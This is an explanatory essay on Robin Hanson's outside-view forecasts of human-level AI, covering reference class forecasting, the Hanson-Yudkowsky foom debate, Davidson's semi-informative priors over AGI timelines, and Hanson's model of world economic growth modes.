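# Robin Hanson's outside-view forecasts of AI and the record of AI predictions

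## Robin Hanson, the outside view and the question of AI's pace

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has written about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1990s. He expects human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human mental work at least as well as people can, to come through many small advances, probably a century or more from now. After that he expects the world economy to grow far faster than it does today. His forecasts rely heavily on what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting a case from the statistics of similar past cases. Someone taking the inside view reasons about the parts and causes of the case itself, for example by studying the newest AI systems, listing what they still cannot do and guessing how long engineers will need to fix it. Hanson prefers to look at how long similar problems have taken to solve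 in the past.

### Inside and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew this distinction in the 1970s, and Kahneman traced it to an embarrassment of his own. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalled persuading officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgment and decision making, then putting together a team to write the textbook. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

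He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40 percent of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it below average, "but not by much." The group talked for a few minutes and carried on as if nothing had happened. It finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the text.

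Fox's own written guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew how other teams had fared but had never connected that history with his forecast for this one. His colleagues had extrapolated from the chapters they had already finished, which were easier than the rest and were written when commitment was highest. Nobody could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. He argues more generally that a well-chosen reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison, gives a rough idea of the answer. It provides what he calls a baseline prediction, the forecast you would make knowing only the category. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, you guess the average height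 of women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you guess higher.

An early statement of the idea is *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a technical report for the US Department of Defense that called the two approaches "internal" and "external". The phrase "inside view" appears in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993). The 1977 report divides a forecaster's information into singular information about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot, and distributional information about how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

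In planning, that habit produces the planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. A building opens on time only if materials arrive, workers do not strike and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. With ten independent hazards of 10 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A forecaster taking the outside view estimates the completion time from how long similar buildings usually take, without listing the hazards.

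Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw away what they know about the case. Their procedure combines both kinds of information in five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the spread of outcomes in it, and makes an intuitive guess about the case at hand. Next comes a judgment of how well such guesses predict outcomes, in the form of a correlation ρ between 0 (no better than chance) and 1 (perfect). The last step pulls the guess toward the class average:

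corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive guess − class average)

Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type average 4,000. The publisher believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The harder a kind of outcome is to predict, the lower the correlation and the more weight the formula gives to the average of past cases. If the correlation is zero, the forecast equals that average, whatever the publisher thinks of the manuscript.

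Knowing the details of a case also narrows the range of likely outcomes less than people suppose. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, when people gave a range they were 98 percent sure contained the true value, the value typically fell outside it more than 25 percent of the time, instead of the expected 2 percent or so. They calculate that a publisher whose guesses correlate 0.4 with sales should give a single book a range 92 percent as wide as the range for the whole class of books.

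Kahneman and Tversky also note in their report that some questions are close to unique, so few or no past outcomes bear on them. One of their two examples is the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukemia, and the arrival of human-level AI is a similar question. They suggest that a forecaster can sometimes get around the problem by predicting a different quantity. The costs of development projects in different technologies have little in common, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets can be compared. Hanson takes a similar approach to AI. There are no earlier arrivals of human-level AI to average, so he looks at quantities that do have a record, such as the growth of the world economy, the progress of AI's subfields and the size of single innovations.

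In October 2005, Hanson sent a futurist mailing list a message titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005). He shared a summary of the psychologists' distinction and said it obviously applied to the list's own forecasts. He suggested that people may overestimate technical change because they picture the process that will produce an innovation and never check how long similar innovations have taken.

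### From AI research to economics

Hanson once made the kind of forecast he now distrusts. He wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that in 1983, as a 25-year-old graduate student in physics, he read about dramatic new demonstrations of AI and concluded that machines must be getting close to surpassing people at most thinking. He quit school and headed for Silicon Valley, but he wrote that his conclusion had been "quite wrong."

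Hanson worked in AI for about nine years. His curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science from the University of Chicago in 1984, then machine learning research at Lockheed's Artificial Intelligence Center until 1989 and work on Bayesian statistics at NASA's Ames Research Center until 1993. Probability was then an unfashionable approach to AI. In his 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson recalled presenting a paper on it at the main international AI conference in 1991, where a questioner asked how the work could be AI when it used math.

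He then changed fields, took a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology and joined George Mason in 1999. Economists know him best for prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price is a running estimate of the event's probability. According to his official biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, he began working on them in 1988 and was a principal architect of the first such market inside a company, at the software firm Xanadu in 1990. He has also proposed "futarchy", a form of government that relies on prediction markets. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would.

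### A forecast in two halves

The part of Hanson's forecast that puts human-level AI far off has changed little over the years. In *AI Progress Estimate* he wrote that at current rates it was probably at least a century away, and perhaps a great many centuries. He expressed the same view in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. When GPT-3 and DALL-E were new, Hanson gave a median date of roughly 2150. He was very uncertain about that date, but was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He also thought brain emulations were a bit more likely to reach human level first than systems built on language models.

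He expects rapid growth afterwards. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker, Hanson thinks an open economy could double every few months or faster, and that the first five years would change the world more than the past three hundred have. In an earlier magazine essay, quoted by Econlib (2008), he put the doubling time at between a week and a month.

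Hanson supports these separate claims with different evidence. He bases the late date on what AI researchers have told him about progress in their own subfields, the resemblance of each AI boom to earlier ones, and the tiny share of world income spent on AI. He bases the small steps on studies of innovation in general, which find mostly small improvements and an occasional larger one. He bases the claim about growth on the few times in history when the economy switched to a faster growth mode, meaning a long period of roughly steady growth, such as the farming or industrial era. He also argues that factories could turn out machine workers quickly, whereas a human population takes decades to double.

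The growth claim is also conditional, since it describes what would follow if cheap human-level AI existed. Someone who expects such AI in 2030 can therefore accept it. If the AI did arrive in 2030, Hanson's date would be wrong, but his growth forecast would still have to be tested. That forecast would also remain untested if a century passed without human-level AI, even though his date would have held up.

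Hanson's writings on growth show that the two halves are only loosely connected. In a 1998 abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he wrote that historical trends suggested a switch to very fast growth in roughly a century and a half, though a new technology might bring it sooner. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he described history as a series of abrupt jumps in the growth rate and suggested that another was "perhaps just around the corner". The estimate of a century or more in his 2012 post came instead from asking AI researchers about AI.

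### Three questions about pace

People who argue about how fast AI will come often conflate three questions: when human-level AI will arrive, how smoothly capability will rise on the way, and whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson separated timing from lumpiness, his term for how far total progress depends on a few large advances instead of many small ones. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is two hundred years. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, or nearly 10 percent over the first twenty years. If it depends on a long accumulation of small advances, the total time might vary by only a tenth or so either way, and the chance of arrival in the first twenty years is close to nil. Society therefore has a reason to prepare at once in the first case but can expect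 plenty of warning in the second.

Inconsistent vocabulary has made the confusion worse. Writers on AI call the passage from roughly human-level systems to vastly superhuman ones a "takeoff". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Others use "slow" for a takeoff without sudden jumps, however long it lasts. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* links the confusion to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who popularized the term and expected both smooth progress and a later arrival. It adds that smooth progress might well be quicker in calendar time, because AI would be helping to build better AI throughout. The word "slow" also fits Hanson's forecast badly, because he expects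 AI to arrive late and by small steps, but the economy to double every few months afterward.

Whether one project could leave the rest behind depends on how advances spread. A book of Hanson's exchanges with Eliezer Yudkowsky opens with Hanson's November 2008 post "Fund UberTool?". In it, Hanson notes that some tools help improve each other, and he considers a firm that builds its business on an especially favorable set of them. Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog with Hanson, thought something similar was likely for AI, in a scenario called "foom" where one system improves itself within days or weeks until it surpasses the rest of the world. Hanson thought foom was possible but that Yudkowsky overestimated its probability.

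Foom combines a sudden jump with a single winner, but either could happen without the other. A table in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* includes an entry for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which AI develops without a discontinuity and one project still gets massively ahead, either by outspending its rivals or by turning a small lead into a large one. A sudden breakthrough might also produce no single winner, if rivals copied it before its inventor gained much from it.

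### What counts as human-level AI

Two forecasters can agree about the technology and still give dates decades apart if they mean different things by human-level AI. The magazine Return asked Hanson and five others for the year by which they were 50 percent confident that a machine would "match or exceed most humans in every learning, reasoning, or intellectual domain". The word "every" makes the date later, because the machine must succeed even in the domain that takes longest, while "most humans" makes it earlier, because the machine need not equal the best physicist or novelist. The definition also sets no limit on price. A system that equaled a human worker at a thousand times the wage would pass Return's test, but it would not set off the growth that Hanson expects, which requires machines about as cheap as people.

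It is much easier for a machine to match people at one task than at nearly all tasks. Hanson told AI Impacts that in the 1960s people assumed a machine able to play chess could do anything. Several decades later, Boi Faltings, who works on constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions at once), told Hanson that programs in that field had surpassed human ability twenty years earlier.

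Forecast dates also shift when the question is about jobs instead of abilities. Hanson pointed to a survey in which researchers put most people losing their jobs about twice as far in the future as computers being able to do almost everything. He took the gap as a sign of careless answers, because he reasoned that employers will use computers if they can do everything more cheaply. But job losses depend on how quickly employers buy the machines, what the law permits and whether customers still want a person, as well as on what the machines can do.

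## Choosing which past cases to compare with

After deciding what counts as human-level AI, a forecaster chooses a reference class, and the rest of Kahneman and Tversky's procedure depends on that choice. Yudkowsky gives an easy example in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). A student plans to finish an assignment eight days before the deadline. The student planned to finish the last three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, but finished them one, one and two days early. The sensible forecast is one day early, even if the student says this time is different.

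Yudkowsky cites experiments that support this advice. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which was when they said they had finished similar work in the past. In a study of Christmas shopping, planning in detail made people's forecasts worse. Those who first described exactly where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who just gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average.

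In the homework case, the class is obvious because the earlier assignments are so much like the next one. With AI, the forecast depends mostly on which class the forecaster chooses. A forecaster who classes today's AI with earlier AI booms will expect the excitement to fade before machines can do most work. One who classes it with ordinary software will expect a long series of useful programs, each good at a limited job. Grouping it with steam power and electricity, which economists call general-purpose technologies, suggests that it will change most industries but take decades to do it. Hanson's class, changes in growth mode, suggests a sudden switch to much faster growth. AI fits all four descriptions, and a forecaster cannot tell from the statistics of each class which one to use.

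### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a fifty-year-old man will live to eighty. He smokes, runs marathons and comes from a long-lived family, and each of these groups has a different survival rate. The insurer could look only at people who share all his traits, but each added trait leaves fewer people to count. A forecaster who narrows the class this way for human-level AI ends up with no past cases.

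The problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define a probability as the frequency of an outcome within a class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper that the other main theories of probability also face forms of it, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He thinks the versions of these theories that avoid the problem do so by giving too little guidance about which probabilities a person should have. If he is right, a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by calling the forecast a personal judgment.

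Yudkowsky calls arguments over which past cases to compare with "reference class tennis". A contributor to the forum LessWrong, writing as taw, grouped predictions of superhuman AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by taw's count had never come true. Hanson grouped superhuman AI with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. Whatever happens, one of the three can say afterward that AI resembled the cases he chose.

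### Hanson's case for tested abstractions

Hanson answers this kind of objection by arguing that some classes suit a given purpose better than others. His posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) give the example of a hammer. Someone who wants to know how hard it is to carry around needs its volume and mass, while someone who wants to hang it on a wall as decoration cares about its texture and color. A mask with the same texture and color is a good comparison only for the second person. Hanson calls each such selection of features an abstraction, and he thinks an abstraction should be judged only by whether it gives useful insight into the matter at hand.

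Hanson chose to analyze the creation of machine minds with the abstractions that economists use to study innovation and growth. He argued that, in those terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are similar enough to AI to be informative. He trusted these abstractions because thousands of researchers had spent decades trying them on other cases. He explained in "Test Near, Apply Far" that such testing matters because theories about remote things are very easy to invent, and there is little data to show that they are wrong. If a physicist explains the vast voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter, for example, people should ask where nearby they could find or make some. When companies sometimes asked Hanson whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future, he said yes, but advised anyone with doubts to test the markets against rival methods on topics that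 allow many forecasts in a short time.

Hanson also had a psychological reason to distrust elaborate stories about the far future. His November 2008 post "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", reprinted in *Our Thinking*, drew on an article in *Science* which reported that people describe things remote in time, space or social connection in broader terms and judge them with more confidence. Students were surer that an experiment would confirm a theory if they expected it to happen later, and people accepted longer odds in bets about more distant events. Hanson concluded that we are "primed" to see history as a march toward a global conflict with an alien enemy, and to overlook the possibility of trillions of varied future creatures mostly getting along. He added that such a picture could still be true despite the bias.

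This bias is also a problem for Hanson's method. The same research found that distance makes people predict from the overall trend and neglect local departures from it. Hanson's list of likely errors about the far future includes relying too much on "trends, theories, and loose abstractions", and a forecast from a handful of past growth modes relies on all three. The psychology is a reason to be less confident in any forecast about remote events, but not a reason to prefer growth statistics to a causal argument about AI.

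### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky replied that people need causal reasoning to choose the abstraction. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume and mass, but it would be terrible to carry in a tool kit. Anyone can see this by imagining trying to pack it, and can then add shape to the list of relevant features. Similarly, he argued, a forecaster who groups farming, industry and self-improving AI under the word "singularity" has already made most of the argument, and should explain what causes them to behave alike.

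His other complaint was that the same history can support several abstractions. One of his examples was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. One could describe it as growth over calendar time, as the return on growing investments in factories and research, or as the product of engineers who think at a certain speed. All three descriptions fit the past, but they give different forecasts for a world in which the engineers are computer programs that run faster on each new chip.

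Hanson answered that Yudkowsky's own abstractions had faced no such tests, and that nobody should trust an untested idea merely because it would be convenient to have one. Yudkowsky asked how anyone following Hanson's rule could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas they could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. That is a large concession if human-level AI is as new as human intelligence once was. Yudkowsky also asked how many new assumptions can be added to a standard model before it counts as untested. He noted that Hanson's own paper on growth with machine intelligence modeled machine workers becoming cheaper but did not discuss minds that think faster than people. Hanson said that simple growth models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into one quantity of labor. This explains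 his modeling choice but gives no general rule for when a model counts as untested.

Yudkowsky divides forecasting problems into three kinds. In the first, forecasters can predict each part precisely, as when engineers plot a moon rocket's path before anyone has flown it. In the second, which includes homework and building projects, past cases work better than detailed planning. In the third, the underlying causes change, so he expects the outside view to fail too. There he recommends a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster considers the causes at work and draws only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side. For example, he was confident that technology would advance faster if minds running a million times faster than human brains did the engineering, but he would not say how much faster or whether growth would still be exponential.

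A claim this modest is easier to defend than a date, but it is harder to score and settles less of the dispute. Hanson also expects growth to speed up after machines replace human workers, so the example does not decide between him and Yudkowsky. They disagreed mainly about foom, and Yudkowsky's case for it needed a longer chain of reasoning. Hanson treated his statistics as tentative. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the historical series of growth modes failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

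In the 2010 essay Yudkowsky also charged that people use the phrase "outside view" to end arguments. Hanson had told readers in June 2008 to expect "excuses" for why the next change of growth mode would be an exception, and had attributed them partly to a wish to show off inside knowledge. Yudkowsky thought this made further argument look like vanity. He wrote that the homework studies justify ignoring a student's reasons because researchers have many near-identical cases in which those reasons made forecasts worse. No one has a similar record for arguments about self-improving AI.

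Hanson objected in the comments that he had kept discussing the subject long after the 2008 post and had offered much more than one projection. He described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. Toward the outside end, people use features of widely known value and short chains of inference, and toward the inside end they use less familiar concepts and longer chains. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to stop discussion, but still thought people tend to look for a class that supports what they already believe. When Hanson suggested that the obvious class for future contact with aliens was past cases of contact, Yudkowsky asked why not instead plot how contacts became more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. Yudkowsky advised listing the past events as bare facts, without a label such as "singularity", and seeing how much they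 still imply about the next one.

### One phrase for many methods

By 2021 the phrase "outside view" had spread so widely that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using it. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including using reference classes, extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea is too weird. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines was on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

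Kokotajlo worries that these other methods benefit from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. For example, if someone adds ten years to a forecast because enthusiasts tend to be too optimistic, they have chosen that number by intuition and may have ignored biases in the other direction. He would keep all the methods but call each by its own name. He also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Hanson's comparison of AI with farming and industry is an analogy combined with a trend, because it uses only a few very different events.

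A reviewer on LessWrong replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Another reader still found the two terms useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms, but agreed that "outside view" made Hanson's growth argument sound stronger than it was.

### A forecast from failure alone

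Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is an unusually pure numerical version of the outside view. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and knows only how much effort has gone into the field since then and that no one has yet built AGI. He then asks what probability that person should give to AGI arriving by a certain year.

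Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, pretend to have seen one success and *b* failures, so that the chance of success in the first year is 1/(*b* + 1). After *n* real years of failure, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(*b* + *n* + 1). The chance of failing again in each of the next *m* years is

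(*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1) × (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2) × … × (*b* + *n* + *m* − 1)/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). The chance of at least one success is therefore

*m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

Laplace's rule sets *b* at 1, which makes the first-year chance 1/2. After seventy years of failure, from 1957 through 2026, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(1 + 70 + 10), or about 12 percent. A first-year chance of 1/100 lowers that to about 6 percent, and 1/300 lowers it to about 3 percent.

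Davidson rejects Laplace's starting point because it implies that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of building AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. He uses four reference classes to find a better starting point. For each class, the table gives the first-year chance he draws from it and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, calculated with the formula above (*n* = 64, *m* = 16).

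| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance by 2036 | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4%; 12% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | below 9%, or below 4% | Weakly informative |
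| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. He then lowered his cautious estimate because he had picked successes. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a first-year chance of AGI between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

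The forecast also depends on when one starts counting failures. If the first-year chance is 1/100, counting from 1956 gives an 8.9 percent chance by 2036, and counting from 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 12 percent. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, gives 0.22 percent. Davidson replies that those ancient years should count for much less because technology advanced so slowly then.

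Davidson also tried defining a trial by research effort or computing power instead of calendar time. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 percent with calendar years to 8 percent with researchers' working years and 15 percent with computing power. After weighting these versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated about 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and about 20 percent by 2100.

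Past failure is weak evidence that AGI is far off. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, sixty-four years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/364. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5 percent must have believed, before anyone began work on it, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Hájek and Hanson both reviewed Davidson's work. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by complaining about mathematical papers that make readers dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. The most important assumption in Davidson's model is the chance of AGI in the first year. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the model from the research group Epoch AI, doubted that a "first trial" was a clear enough idea to have a probability. Davidson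 replies to this sort of objection that the trials are only a convenience. A forecaster can start with a judgment such as a 10 percent chance of AGI in the first twenty years and get almost the same forecast whether a trial lasts a month or a year.

The constant yearly chance is harder to reconcile with Hanson's view of AI, because it suits a single breakthrough and he expects a long accumulation of small advances. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Their yearly chances began much lower but came within a factor of two of the simple model's after a few decades. The results are similar because the models assume no knowledge of how many steps remain, whereas Hanson's late date depends on researchers' rough sense of how much is left.

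Davidson leaves out all evidence about how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, and acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems then were far from AGI. But the calendar-year formula gives the same 3 percent chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 whether AI has not improved since 2021 or is within a year of matching people at everything.

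## Extrapolating the growth history of the world economy

Hanson's best-known outside-view forecast relies on how fast the world economy has grown over the past two million years, and it too takes no account of how capable AI systems are. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided that time into a few growth modes and measured how much faster each was than the one before. He then projected when another might begin and how fast the economy would double once it did. The results below come from the paper's May 2000 revision.

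### Output before anyone measured it

World product is the market value of everything the world produces in a year. Economists can estimate it from economic records only for the last century or two. For earlier times, Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred output from population. Through most of history, people who found ways to grow more food raised more children and stayed about as poor as before, so population is a fair guide to output. De Long also assumed a simple relation between population growth and output per person, which let him estimate the second from the first.

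Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onward. The figures for earlier dates came from a single source that was forty years out of date, and he replaced them with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. All but two of the 54 points in his series fall in the last 12,000 years.

A common estimate of the world population in 10,000 BC is four million. Growing from ten thousand to four million over two million years takes between eight and nine doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Hanson's models give almost exactly that rate for the whole hunting era, so a handful of population guesses determine the rate.

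Hanson also took an earlier growth mode from biology to compare with hunting. The largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, about 16 times since 550 million BC. He acknowledges that brain size is not a measure of output.

### Two formulas for a sequence of modes

His first model adds up four quantities, each growing exponentially, which means with a fixed doubling time:

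W(t) = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + A₃ × 2^(t/D₃) + A₄ × 2^(t/D₄)

W(t) is world product in year t. Each term represents one growth mode, where D is its doubling time and A is its size at t = 0. A fast-growing term that starts tiny makes no visible difference for a very long time, then overtakes the others within a few of its own doublings. Hanson chose the values of A and D that best fit his data.

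Three terms gave a visibly worse fit than four. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no recognizable era. Hanson thought the model needed it only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than simple addition allows. His second model therefore uses a formula with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which economists use to describe how easily one thing can replace another:

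C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the sizes of two modes, and a sets how abruptly the economy switches between them. When a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. When a is very large, the result is close to whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is sudden. When a is close to 0, the switch is very slow. Hanson combined hunting and farming first and then added industry, with a second power b:

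W = C(C(hunting, farming, a), industry, b)

The combined economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. If x is the size of the old mode and y is the size of the new one, the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). For the switch from hunting to farming, Hanson's best fit was a = 2.4, so farming had 84 percent of the weight once it was twice the size of hunting. For the switch to industry, the corresponding exponent was b = 0.094, so industry had only 52 percent of the weight when it was twice the size of farming. He reads the first result as substitution, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, and the second as complementarity, since better farming freed workers for factories and factory technology improved farms.

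The table converts Hanson's results, which he reports as numbers of doublings, into ordinary multiples.

| Model and mode | Begins to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in world product due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | 150 times (over brain growth) | 420-fold |
| Sum: farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 270 times | 180-fold |
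| Sum: unnamed | 1730 | 58 years | 15 times | 9-fold |
| Sum: industry | 1903 | 15 years | 4 times | 80-fold so far |
| CES: hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 150 times (over brain growth) | 480-fold |
| CES: farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 250 times | 190-fold |
| CES: industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 140 times | 590-fold so far |

Both models have eight adjustable values and fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent by Hanson's measure. In the sum model, industry became dominant in 1903 and the economy has already reached its full industrial growth rate. But in the CES model, which Hanson preferred, the economy was still partway through a long transition in 2000, and its doubling time would keep shrinking from 15 years toward 6.

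### From past speed-ups to the next one

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that the speed-ups are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so that each past speed-up is a sample of what the next might be. The calculation is then a division:

next doubling time = current doubling time ÷ past speed-up

In the CES model, 6.3 years divided by the three past speed-ups gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." Dividing the economy's actual doubling time of 15 years by the same speed-ups gives about three to five weeks. The sum model's four speed-ups give a wider range, from less than three weeks to four years, mostly because the model counts the unnamed 58-year mode like the others.

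Popular accounts, such as Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, usually say that growth sped up 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. The 60 comes from comparing farming's doubling time of about 900 years with today's 15. Another speed-up of 250 or 60 times would cut today's doubling time to about three weeks or three months. But Econlib quotes a range of a week to a month from Hanson's 2008 essay. That range fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, which gives 9 days and 38 days, so Hanson may have mixed today's observed rate with the faster one in his CES model.

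To estimate when the next growth mode would begin, Hanson assumed that each mode multiplies world product by a similar amount before the next one takes over. The sum model gave sample dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066, or 2162 if industry lasts through as many doublings as brain growth did. The CES model gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and 2072 from brain growth. Counting only the growth of the industrial term moved these dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. From this range of dates, Hanson concluded that a change within the next century was likely.

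Hanson has usually expected the transition itself to take between five and ten years. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he explained that each past transition took less time than one doubling in the mode before it. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* says that growth sped up from roughly 100,000 to 5,000 years ago on the way to farming, and from roughly 1600 to 1900 on the way to industry. Those periods are about two-fifths of a hunting-era doubling and a third of a farming-era one. The same fractions of the industrial era's 15-year doubling time come to five or six years, and the post predicts a change within five. In the talk, he allowed ten years or less, followed by a year or two in which the economy doubled monthly until something else happened.

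Hanson's forecasts have changed over the years in both date and speed. The earliest appeared on a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), and the latest is in his 2023 post *AI Risk Again*.

| Forecast | When the next mode begins | Its doubling time | Length of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, June 1998 | Within about 50 years | One month to four years | Not given |
| Hanson, May 2000 | Within the next century | Perhaps as short as two weeks | About six years, in an illustration |
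| *AI Risk Again*, 2023 | In the next few centuries | A few months or less | About a decade |

His other estimate from June 1998, a century and a half, came from a different model in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), based on the supply of investment. His confidence varied too. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), he told the mailing list that he "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century, while in one version of the paper's abstract he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

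### Testing the growth modes

The CES model contains only two transitions between human economies, and two cases are very weak evidence about a third. If all the speed-ups are independent draws from one distribution, the next is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has only a one in three chance of falling between the two past values. Counting the switch from brain growth to hunting as a third case raises the chance to one in two, but only if we accept that the size of animal brains and the output of farms belong in the same series. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is narrow because three numbers happened to be close.

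A forecaster can also test the method on the transition from farming to industry, using only the CES model's figures for hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by the speed-up from hunting to farming, about 250, gives a doubling time of under four years for the next mode. The model's own figure for industry is 6.3 years and the observed one is 15 or more, so the estimate is too short but of the right order of magnitude. The predicted date is much less accurate. Farming would have needed nearly nine doublings, or about 8,100 years, to multiply world product as much as hunting had. That puts the start of the industrial mode around AD 3200 instead of 2020.

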